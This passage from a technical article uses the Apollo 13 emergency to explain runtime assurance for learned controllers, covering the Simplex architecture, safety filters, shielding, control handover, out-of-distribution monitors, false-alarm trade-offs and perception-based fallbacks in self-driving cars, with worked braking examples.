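The lunar module's engine affected the risks of the flight even before the tank burst. Apollo 8, 10 and 11 flew to the Moon on free-return trajectories, so if the main engine failed on the way, the crew would need only small thrusters to correct their course. Apollo 12 was the first to leave the free return partway, and Apollo 13 did the same. According to Goodman, the propellant this saved allowed more payload and more time to hover before landing.

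Once the crew had left the free-return path and were near the Moon, the small thrusters could no longer get them home. Mission rules therefore allowed them to leave that path only if the lunar module's descent engine was available as a backup for the main engine. In effect, NASA used the backup to justify a path on which losing both engines would be fatal.

This was a reasonable trade, and the descent engine worked, but the Apollo 13 crew had less room for error. They had to start a cold spacecraft, align it and fire its engine just to return to a path to Earth. On Apollo 11's path, they would already have been on their way home and could have concentrated on staying alive.

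The same thing can happen with a fallback for a learned controller. A company might add one for safety, then rely on it to let its cars drive faster or in worse weather. If the company also counts the fallback as extra protection, it has counted the same safety margin twice.

### What NASA changed

The Review Board cautiously recommended that NASA review the supplies and emergency equipment in the lunar and command modules and decide whether to make them more useful in "a 'lifeboat' mode". It also asked NASA to pay careful attention to the lunar module's electrical faults. It did not ask for a rehearsed procedure for every emergency because it considered that impractical.

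Interbartolo reports that for Apollo 14, NASA added a fifth battery to the lunar module's descent stage, for use in a similar emergency on the way home from the Moon. NASA also added circuit protection to the cable that carried power between the two craft. Interbartolo cites the incompatible carbon dioxide canisters as an example of what the Board wanted NASA to review, but does not list a common canister among the changes.

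Much of the other work was on the main ship. NASA redesigned the oxygen tanks, added a third, and put an extra battery in the service module that could power the command module. These changes made a crew less likely to need the lunar module as a lifeboat. They also helped on the way home, when the crew would no longer have the lunar module.

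## How does a simple controller take over from a learned one?

Nearly two hours passed between the burst on Apollo 13 and the crew's move into the lunar module, and people made every decision. A learned controller can drive a car into danger in less than a second, so a program has to decide when to switch to the simple controller. Engineers have to give that program a rule they can prove safe. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

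### Two controllers and a monitor

Simplex began as a way to let engineers replace control software in a running machine, even if the new software had errors (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). A learned controller poses much the same problem because it too may have errors. Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust, and proposed relying on simplicity instead.

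Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. A computer can run the fast program, check that its output is sorted, and run the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. A small protective layer lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete any items. With both safeguards, the final list is always correct, even if the fast program doesn't work.

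There is often no way to check whether a command steering a machine is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it could, Sha gives the command "the benefit of doubt" and lets it go ahead, even though it may be wrong.

This means that nearly all the proof concerns the fallback and the monitor. The fallback must keep the machine safe from every state in a known region, and the monitor must hand control to the fallback before the machine leaves that region. The learned controller can issue any command, and it could even be a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that gives morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

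The learned controller can still do harm without sending a bad command. If it overwrites the fallback's memory or takes up all the processor's time, the machine may crash with no working fallback. Engineers don't have to verify the network's decisions, but Sha does require them to verify that faults in the program running it cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, and that the fallback always runs on time.

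The Boeing 777 airliner has a similar arrangement, though neither of its controllers is learned. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha was writing. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

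### The rule for handing over

To state the rule exactly, let s be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. Let u be a command and w a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Then f(s, u, w) is the state at the next check. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. R has to meet two conditions:

- No state in R is unsafe.
- From any state in R, the fallback's own command leads to another state in R, whatever the disturbance.

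The monitor allows the learned controller's command u only if f(s, u, w) is in R for every possible disturbance w. Otherwise, the machine carries out the fallback's command.

A machine that starts in R and follows this rule never leaves R. At the first check, either the learned controller's command passes and the next state is in R, or the fallback acts and the second condition keeps the machine in R. The same reasoning then applies at every later check. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose u, so nobody has to verify the learned controller.

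The rule as written covers only the moments when the monitor checks, and a car can hit something between checks. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) warn designers in *The Safety Filter* to make sure the machine is safe then too. The full rule is therefore to allow a command only if every state it can lead to before the next check is recoverable.

NASA's rule for leaving the free-return trajectory, which required the lunar module's engine as a backup, had the same form.

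### A worked example with brakes

A learned controller is driving a car at 15 metres per second (34 mph) toward a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The fallback can only brake, at 6 m/s², and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Since the monitor has to allow for the worst command, it assumes full acceleration until the next check:

1. The car covers 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.515 metres.
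2. Its speed rises to 15.3 m/s.
3. Braking from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b), which is 15.3²/12 = 19.51 metres.
4. The total is 21.02 metres.

If the obstacle is nearer than about 21.0 metres, the fallback must take over immediately. A monitor that reads the learned controller's actual command can allow a slightly shorter distance. For example, if the command is to hold speed, the car needs only 20.25 metres.

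On a wet road the same brakes might manage only 3 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 39.02 metres, and the fallback must take over at about 40.5 metres. The monitor doesn't necessarily know that the road is wet, though, and its assumption may be wrong in either direction:

| Actual road | Road the monitor assumes | Fallback takes over at | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 21.0 m | Car stops just short of the obstacle |
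| Wet | Wet | 40.5 m | Car stops just short of the obstacle |
| Wet | Dry | 21.0 m | Car hits the obstacle at 10.8 m/s (24 mph) |
| Dry | Wet | 40.5 m | Car stops 19.5 m too early |

When the monitor is wrongly set for a dry road, the car hits the obstacle at 71% of the speed it had when braking began. Half the braking force removes only half the car's energy over the same distance, and energy is proportional to the square of speed. The monitor and the fallback both work as designed, but an engineer gave them one wrong number.

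A monitor that always assumed a wet road would prevent that crash, but the car would be frustrating to ride in. At 15 m/s, a driver who keeps a two-second gap is 30 metres behind the car in front. If the monitor also treated that car as stationary, it would brake in ordinary traffic.

### Finding the recoverable region

For a car and a wall, one formula gives the whole recoverable region. An aircraft or a walking robot has many more quantities to track, and engineers use several mathematical methods to find a region they can prove safe.

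A Lyapunov function gives every state a number, V, that works like height in a bowl. V is zero at the state the fallback aims for and positive everywhere else. It falls whenever the fallback is in control, so the machine can't climb above the height it was at when the fallback took over. If no unsafe state lies at or below height c, every state with V ≤ c is recoverable.

For example, a fallback might steer a car back toward the center of its lane. If x is the car's distance from the center in metres, the fallback makes x change at a rate of −0.5x per second. With V = x², V changes at a rate of 2x × (−0.5x) = −x², which is negative everywhere except at the center. If the lane's edge is 1 metre from the center, the region where V ≤ c is safe for any positive c below 1.

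When the machine's state involves several quantities, x is a list of numbers, and engineers often use V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of weights. If the fallback makes the machine follow dx/dt = Ax, they can find P by solving AᵀP + PA = −Q, where Q is a positive definite matrix they choose. The resulting region is always an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The true recoverable region usually has a more complicated shape, so the ellipse leaves out many states that the fallback could handle.

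The choice of c also matters because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, a machine can be stable without being safe. For example, a robot might reliably return to its charging station by driving through a glass door.

Engineers can also design the fallback to suit the method. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) look for fallbacks that have the largest possible safe region and correct the machine's course by a deadline.

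Reachability analysis tracks a set of states forward in time. The computer starts with a set X and calculates every state the machine could reach next under the fallback, given any allowed disturbance. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, and the last one lies where the fallback can hold the machine indefinitely, every state in X is recoverable.

In the braking example, the car's speed might be anywhere from 14.7 to 15.3 m/s and its deceleration anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5 m/s². It would then stop in 16.6 to 21.3 metres, and the monitor has to use 21.3.

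For more complicated machines, the exact set has a curved shape that is hard to calculate, so the computer encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box includes some states the machine can't reach, and because each step starts from the whole previous box, the excess grows. This errs on the side of safety, but after enough steps the boxes may overlap with dangerous states the machine could never reach.

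A barrier function, B, measures the safety margin. It is negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in the region that engineers want to prove safe. The margin is allowed to shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero:

dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

Here dB/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under a given command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(B) = γB, with γ positive. If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres can shrink at up to 20 metres per second, a margin of 2 metres can shrink at up to 2 metres per second, and a margin of zero cannot shrink. Yang, Islam and colleagues used barrier functions to find the recoverable region for a Simplex design and combined them with a short reachability calculation at each check.

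A good barrier function is hard to find, so some researchers train a neural network to act as one. This puts a learned component in the part of the system that everyone has to trust, and proving the network correct for every possible state may take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) have a conventional program check the network during operation, only for states the machine could reach soon. This can take far fewer tests. For a machine with six quantities, checking 100 values of each means testing a trillion combinations, but a single path through them might need only about 100 tests.

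### Changing a command instead of replacing the controller

Full switching is a crude response to a small error. A learned controller that asks for slightly too much acceleration gets an emergency stop. A safety filter replaces the proposed command p with the closest safe command. It chooses u so that

‖u − p‖² is as small as possible, and f(s, u, w) is in R for every allowed w

The engines, brakes or motors must also be able to carry out u. If p is safe, the filter does not change it. Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter of this kind would let engineers design the main controller for its task without considering safety.

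A filter that makes the smallest change at each moment can still produce a violent stop. In the braking example, the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² when the car is 21.0 metres from the obstacle. Full switching would brake at 6 m/s², whereas the filter would only reduce the acceleration to 2.9 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would have no margin left and the filter would have to brake fully anyway.

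A barrier function spreads the intervention over a longer distance. If D is the distance to the obstacle, the margin on a dry road is B = D − v²/12, and the barrier condition limits acceleration to 6(γB/v − 1). With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the filter starts to reduce full acceleration 41 metres from the obstacle and makes the car brake once it is closer than 34 metres. The braking becomes harder as the margin shrinks, reaching 6 m/s² when the margin is zero. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. With γ = 10, the car could still accelerate fully until it was 21 metres from the obstacle.

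*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes practical weaknesses of safety filters. For some machines the computer can solve the optimization quickly, but for others it is not guaranteed to finish before the next command is due. Several limits can conflict so that no command satisfies them all. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter may also turn on and off rapidly, which wears out motors.

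Blending avoids the optimization by mixing the two controllers' commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on a modified F-16 fighter jet with a human pilot as the main controller. Their system simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It finds h, the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have, and sends the command

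u = (1 − λ)p + λq, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here p is the pilot's command and q is the backup's. A negative h counts as zero. With β = 1, a margin of 3 units gives the backup 5% of the control, a margin of 1 gives it 37%, and a margin of zero gives it 100%.

Blending commands from two controllers can be unsafe even when each command is safe on its own. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average steers into the tree. Jäger and colleagues therefore consider blended controllers hard to prove safe. Singletary and colleagues proved their design safe because the backup has full control at the edge of the safe region. The F-16 still bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, as control shifted back and forth between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would have reduced the bobbing, but the team preferred to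 leave the pilot more control.

Shielding suits machines that choose from a list of separate actions. Before a robot vacuum cleaner starts work, for example, a computer can divide the floor into squares and list the safe moves from each one. If the floor is slippery and the robot may slide one square too far, the shield blocks any move toward the stairs from two squares away. The computer must also rule out any square with no safe move, recheck the squares that lead to it, and repeat until nothing changes. During operation, the shield either hides the blocked moves from the learned controller or replaces a blocked choice with a permitted one.

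Looking up a move in such a table is very fast, and the learned controller can choose freely among the safe moves. But the table grows quickly. Ten quantities with 100 values each would need 10²⁰ entries, so shields for complicated machines must use a simplified description of the world. Zheng and colleagues include both shielding and switching in their proposed safety layer for machines that use large pretrained models.

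### Computing safety during operation

Engineers may be unable to prove in advance that a fallback works from every state in a large region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, have the monitor check one specific plan at a time instead:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a way the machine can continue indefinitely. A car might park at the roadside, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that don't cross.
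3. The monitor simulates the plan under every allowed disturbance. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check or arrives late, the machine carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

If the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor is correct, the machine always has a safe plan, because the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The fallback can be wrong, or even be a neural network, so we need to trust the monitor and its model of the machine instead. Mission Control took a similar precaution on Apollo 13 when it read the crew figures for an engine burn to return home before they needed one.

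Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor can guarantee safety simply by rejecting every new plan. They also prove that the learned controller keeps control the whole time if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real fallbacks will fail to find some safe plans and real monitors will reject some, and each of these errors can cause an unnecessary takeover.

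Checking whole plans takes a lot of computing power, which a small robot may not have, so Jäger and colleagues do most of the computation in advance. Their wheeled robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path, and how well its fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A single region that was safe for every bend would be small, so they calculated a separate region for each range of bends. This took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback.

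During operation, the robot estimates which bends it may meet while recovering and uses only the regions for those bends. Its state must lie in all of those regions. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, with 50 milliseconds available between commands.

The robot also had two fallbacks, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that usually recovered sooner. The monitor let the main controller continue as long as either fallback could recover. In simulations with a deliberately faulty main controller, the robot was 0.44 metres off its path on average when a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one fallback or the other. Adding the second fallback therefore let the robot stray only 3 to 5 centimetres further on average before a takeover, which may not justify the extra software.

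### Giving control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the original Simplex design as one in which the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is reasonable after a serious fault, but wasteful if the learned controller made one bad choice in a million. The monitor could return control as soon as the learned controller's command passes the check again, but this can make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

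This can happen in the braking example. With the obstacle 21.0 metres away, the fallback takes over and brakes for 0.1 seconds. The car slows to 14.4 m/s, with 19.53 metres left. At that speed the monitor requires 19.46 metres, so it returns control. The learned controller accelerates, and a tenth of a second later the fallback has to brake again, with about 7 centimetres to spare. The car never breaks the safety rule, but its passengers are thrown back and forth.

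The usual remedy is a stricter test for returning control to the learned controller than for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues describe two such tests. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for some time ahead and return control only if the simulation would not trigger another takeover, or it can wait until the machine is well away from the switching boundary. Jäger and colleagues return control when the Lyapunov function V falls to a set fraction of c, such as 80%. Neither team found that the exact setting made much difference in their tests.

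Returning control makes more sense if the learned controller has improved in the meantime. In Neural Simplex, a program retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps generating commands, which are not carried out, and the program simulates what each would have done. It rewards commands that would have performed well and penalizes any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network.

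A fallback that corrects a network's commands during training without penalizing the network can leave the network dependent on it. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum, using two training algorithms and a million steps of practice for each. In one version, the fallback corrected every unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the corrected command. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own unrecoverable command, and the attempt ended. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the networks trained on corrected commands proposed an unrecoverable command every time, while the penalized networks never did.

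### The cost of a cautious fallback

A fallback also limits the machine while the learned controller is running, because the learned controller may enter only states from which the fallback can recover. If a racing car's fallback can brake only in a straight line, the monitor will prevent fast cornering even if the learned controller is excellent at it. Improving the fallback can therefore increase performance more than improving the learned controller.

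Hsu and colleagues explain that when the safe region is too small, a robot can be perfectly safe but move so little that customers will return it. Early robots that moved among people sometimes froze because no movement seemed safe enough. Some prototype self-driving cars couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the exit.

If a company's cars brake for no visible reason, its designers are under pressure to stop it, and the simplest fix is to have the monitor assume better brakes or milder weather. That makes the ride smoother on most days, but it also makes the car in the table more likely to be on a wet road while its monitor assumes a dry one.

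### What the guarantee depends on

The safety proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real machine behaves very differently. Jäger and colleagues' robot, for example, always stayed within 1 metre of its path in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof and a monitor that looked 0.05 seconds ahead. With the same look-ahead time, the real robot strayed by more than 11 metres. The equations had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration.

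Looking half a second ahead prevented most of these failures in the tests, and three-quarters of a second prevented all of them. The team found these settings by experiment, and they are sensible safety margins, but the proof doesn't show that they are large enough.

A fault in the machine can also make a good model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how a machine responds, so a fallback designed for the undamaged machine may not work after a failure. The Apollo 13 crew found another way to steer when the lunar module's usual stick wasn't adequate, but a simple fallback program can't do that unless an engineer has prepared it for the change.

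The guarantee also covers only the disturbances that the designers allowed for. A 5% downhill slope would reduce the car's braking by about 0.5 m/s² and lengthen its stop by 1.7 metres. If the designers allowed for slopes of up to 5%, the monitor will take over early enough on any of them, but the guarantee doesn't cover a 10% slope. Hsu and colleagues contrast this approach with guarantees that hold only with a high probability. Those can be less restrictive, but they may miss rare and extreme events, which often matter most for a car.

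The monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's state. If a sensor places an obstacle 1 metre too far away, a fallback that brakes at the last safe moment will stop 1 metre too far forward. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, addressed this problem in small laboratory cars by stopping any whose location was too uncertain. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex approach to perception.

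Finally, the computer has to finish its checks in time. Henzinger and colleagues give an exact condition for their monitor. If the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds to make the machine safe, the monitor must check 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish each check in less than ε seconds. The car in the braking example needs 2.55 seconds to stop from 15.3 m/s, so a monitor that observed it every 0.1 seconds would have to check 2.75 seconds ahead in less than 0.1 seconds. The brakes also have to respond promptly. If they took 0.2 seconds to engage, the car would travel another 3 metres and would hit the obstacle if the fallback took over at 21.0 metres.

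## How does the system know when to switch?

A monitor that follows a proven switching rule can still act too late if its information is wrong. On Apollo 13, people did the monitoring. They had plenty of readings, but some were false, and they took well over an hour to accept that the main ship was lost.

### How controllers diagnosed the Apollo 13 fault

*Day 3, part 2* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2015) reproduces what the controllers said to each other after the burst. Sy Liebergot was responsible for the main ship's electricity and oxygen. Within a minute he told the flight director, Gene Kranz, "we've got some instrumentation funnies".

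NASA's Review Board considered it reasonable to suspect the instruments and check them before acting. The voltages and fuel cell currents were normal just after the bang. The gauges for oxygen tank no. 2 showed its pressure at the bottom of the scale and its quantity at the top, which could not both be true, and the quantity gauge had failed nine hours earlier. One fuel cell showed no nitrogen pressure, although its oxygen and hydrogen pressures, which depend on the nitrogen, looked normal. That nitrogen sensor or its wiring had in fact failed.

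In the three minutes between the oxygen valves closing and the two fuel cells stopping, neither the controllers nor the crew noticed that the flow readings were close to zero. The valve indicators didn't help, because they signalled a closure only if the hydrogen valve had shut as well. Had the crew known the oxygen valves were closed, they could have reopened them and kept both cells running until the leaking tank emptied. Once the cells stopped, the flow readings were no longer useful, since a dead cell uses no oxygen. Controllers then spent time trying to reconnect the cells, because they couldn't tell from their data whether a cell was disconnected or had failed.

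The crew also never got a warning that was due before the bang. The pressure in oxygen tank no. 2 passed its alarm limit 24 seconds before the tank failed, but a low-pressure warning from a hydrogen tank was already active, and the alarm system allowed only one warning at a time from that group of tanks. This nuisance warning had gone off several times during the flight. Engineers had set its limit only 1 psi below the pressure at which the hydrogen tank's heaters were supposed to come on. The Board concluded that an earlier alarm could not have saved the oxygen tank, but might have helped people understand what had happened.

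Fourteen minutes after the burst, Lovell looked out of a window and saw gas escaping, which a broken gauge couldn't explain. Kranz reminded the team that they had the lunar module, and added, "Let's solve the problem but let's not make it any worse by guessing." About half an hour after the burst, the crew restored power to the tank's instruments, and controllers realized that the tank had failed. At 48 minutes, Liebergot suggested moving to the lunar module.

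Controllers were more careful with steps they couldn't undo. Permanently closing a fuel cell's valves would end any chance of a Moon landing. Before the crew closed the valves on a second cell, Glynn Lunney, who had taken over from Kranz, asked whether the falling oxygen pressure reading might be wrong. A colleague checked the tank's temperature, which was falling too. The crew still asked for one last confirmation before closing the valves.

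There was time for all this checking because the other oxygen tank leaked so slowly. The Board thought the crew had been right to try to save that oxygen first, though by its account they began activating the lunar module only about 15 minutes before the supply ran out. That left little time, given that the normal way of switching on the module's batteries had also failed. If the tank had emptied in half an hour, the same diagnosis could have left the crew without power before they had started the lunar module.

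### Failures that break nothing

Every clue on Apollo 13, such as falling pressure or a cloud of gas, came from physical damage. A learned controller can go wrong with all its hardware intact, so there may be no such clue.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) study a common example, a network that finds objects around a car using lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. The network may miss a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van but correctly label everything else. The car's path-planning software then receives a normal-looking list of objects with the pedestrian missing.

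A network can't give a confidence score to an object it hasn't found, so low confidence, the obvious signal for switching, may not reveal a miss. The team measured how well the detector's highest confidence score in each frame could separate frames with a missed object from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, low confidence scored 0.436. They think it did worse than guessing because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the network detects with high confidence.

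### What different monitors can miss

A state monitor checks the machine's physical condition, such as its speed, height or distance from a wall. It works the same way whether a bad network, a gust of wind or a burst tyre caused the trouble. But it can miss anything its sensors don't measure, and some quantities change only after the damage is done. Apollo 13's voltages, for example, looked normal for most of the three minutes after two fuel cells lost their oxygen supply.

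A command monitor applies the switching rule to each proposed command, so it can act before the machine moves. But it can miss a dangerous command if its model of the machine or the surroundings is wrong. It can also approve a mistake that poses no immediate danger. For example, a car that turns the wrong way into an empty one-way street may have enough room to brake throughout the turn.

An input monitor estimates whether an input is unlike the network's training data, or whether the network's internal activity suggests uncertainty. Researchers call detecting unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection. The monitor can warn of trouble before the network issues a bad command. But a network can make mistakes on familiar inputs, and it can handle many unfamiliar ones, such as avoiding a bus covered in an advertisement that wasn't in its training data.

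*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) surveys these methods and treats them as only one part of monitoring. The methods need to catch both single odd inputs and gradual shifts in the data as a whole. Other checks have to cover the sensors, the surroundings, the flow of data, and the network's response time and outputs.

Yatbaz and colleagues propose monitoring the detector's internal activity. For each frame, their method calculates five simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each of several hundred channels in the detector's network. A small second network uses these statistics from four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether the detector has missed something. The team tested the method on 6,019 frames from recorded drives. In 918 of them, the detector had missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead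 of the car and 5.5 metres to either side, or placed it more than 3 metres from its true position.

On the same scale, the monitor scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that looked at one frame at a time. Designers can make such a monitor more or less sensitive. The counts below follow from the rates the team measured:

| Share of faulty frames caught | Share of good frames wrongly flagged | Faulty frames missed | False alarms |
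|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 184 | 2,561 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 92 | 3,275 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 46 | 3,872 |

At the 90% setting, four out of five alarms are false. The recordings have two labeled frames a second, so the car would get about one false alarm every second and still miss a tenth of the faulty frames. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for similar monitors on controllers trained by trial and error, a detector with no information would wrongly flag about 95% of good cases to catch 95% of bad ones. The lidar monitor's 75.9% is better, but not by much.

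These figures may understate how useful the monitor is for preventing crashes, since many of the missed objects probably posed no danger. It also needs little computation and no change to the detector. But it is far too unreliable to decide on its own when to brake, and the team presents it as a supporting signal instead of a complete safety system.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can raise many false alarms because it checks so often. Suppose it checks ten times a second and wrongly triggers the fallback once in every million checks. Ten checks a second is 36,000 an hour, so a needless takeover happens about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, all being driven, would have about 36 needless takeovers an hour.

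If a car gets into real danger once in 10,000 hours, the monitor will trigger about 360 needless takeovers for each necessary one. Each needless takeover might be a hard stop in front of a truck, and human operators may stop taking the monitor seriously.

One remedy is to require several alarms in a row before switching. If errors at different checks were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen once in 10¹⁸ attempts. They usually aren't independent, because a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for two more checks also delays the switch by 0.2 seconds, or 3 metres of travel at 15 m/s.

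*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes this trade-off using the delay from a real change in conditions to the alarm and the average time between false alarms. The monitor compares a network's predictions of how other vehicles will move with what they actually do, and checks whether the pattern of errors has changed.

The standard way to do this is to add up evidence. Let f be the probability of the latest error under normal conditions and g its probability under abnormal ones. Each check adds log(g/f) to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h. If the checks are independent, then:

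- the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ checks
- the delay after a real change is roughly h/k checks, where k is the average evidence each check adds under abnormal conditions.

Keeping false alarms down to one in a million checks requires an h of about 13.8. If k is 0.5, the alarm takes about 28 checks, or 2.8 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 41 metres. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises h to 16.1 and adds only 7 metres, which is worthwhile for something like gathering fog. But in the earlier braking example, the fallback had to take control 21 metres from the obstacle, so a monitor that needs 41 metres to raise the alarm would be too late for an obstacle that appears at that distance.

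### When the monitor relies on the network's view of the road

A monitor that applies a braking rule needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. In many self-driving designs, a neural network supplies that distance. If the network misses a stopped truck, the monitor receives data showing a clear road, correctly calculates from that data that the car has room to brake, and lets it drive on.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car's automated system did not detect the obstacle in its path, which was a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier. In the fourth, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The paper does not claim that these faults alone caused the crashes, but such faults would also defeat a braking rule.

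Their solution gives the monitor its own way of finding obstacles. A conventional program takes the lidar readings and calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring laser beams land. A flat road gives a slope near zero, and the back of a car gives a steep one. In the tests on recorded drives, a slope of more than 10 degrees counted as an obstacle. The program doesn't need to distinguish a car from a cow, because the vehicle should avoid hitting either.

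The method is simple enough for engineers to calculate how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. If the program finds an obstacle that the network has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the car brakes. To guarantee this for stationary obstacles, the car must stay below the speed

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the longest delay before it brakes, and D is the distance available for stopping. In the team's simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the program could guarantee detection of the back of a sedan from only about 21 metres away. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit came to 17.71 m/s, or 40 mph. That delay was optimistic. The slowest runs of the program's two main steps took a combined 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

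The team tested the program on 16 clear-weather drives recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In these drives, 7,565 labeled objects posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by eye and concluded that 153 came from labels that were too large or out of place, and the other ten from the program splitting an object in two. That left no real misses. This is impressive, but it depends on the team's own judgment and is little evidence of how the program would perform in fog or rain.

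They then ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds of up to 40 m/s. In a third of them, they hid the vehicle from the main driving software. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were the same as if the car had braked immediately. Above that speed, the car collided more often than it did with immediate braking.

The guarantee doesn't cover vehicles or people moving toward the car. The program also cannot decide whether hitting a deer is better than swerving into traffic. It guards only against objects the network has missed, so if the network has detected the deer, the program leaves the decision to the network, even if that decision is bad.

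### Letting the monitor use part of the network

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an object parked safely beside it. Much of the same team tried to fix this in *Synergistic Simplex* by letting the monitor use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car brakes for an obstacle the network missed in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores any farther to the side.

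Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor from using the output of an unverified network. The design allows it if that output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The monitor can't use the output of an earlier step, such as the program that prepares the sensor data for the detector, because a fault there could hide an obstacle from both the network and the monitor.

In simulation, the team recorded the network driving along an empty road and replayed its commands with an obstacle added. They ran each design ten times in each of two situations:

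| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car never finished the route with either safety design, because each run ended when it stopped. In a separate simulator, the monitor instead reported the missed obstacle to the planning software, which could then choose another path, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

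The improvement adds a risk when the lane estimate is wrong at the same moment the network misses an obstacle. Suppose a bad lane estimate alone causes an unsafe action 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time without protection from the monitor, and a bad lane estimate misleads the monitor half the time. The formulas in *Synergistic Simplex* then give a 20% chance of an unsafe action with the older design, 56% with the new one and 92% with no monitor.

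How much this matters depends on how often both estimates are wrong at the same time. The team's condition prevents either estimate from feeding into the other, but both could still depend on the same earlier step. In these tests, both came from the same trained model, so glare or dirt on a sensor might make both wrong. The team assumed working sensors and correct lane estimates throughout, and ten runs per situation can't show how often both estimates would fail together on a real road.

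### Simple protections that acted on bad data

A fallback that acts on false information can cause an accident, even if it contains no neural network. Two cases from aviation involve the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Both aircraft had conventional software that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

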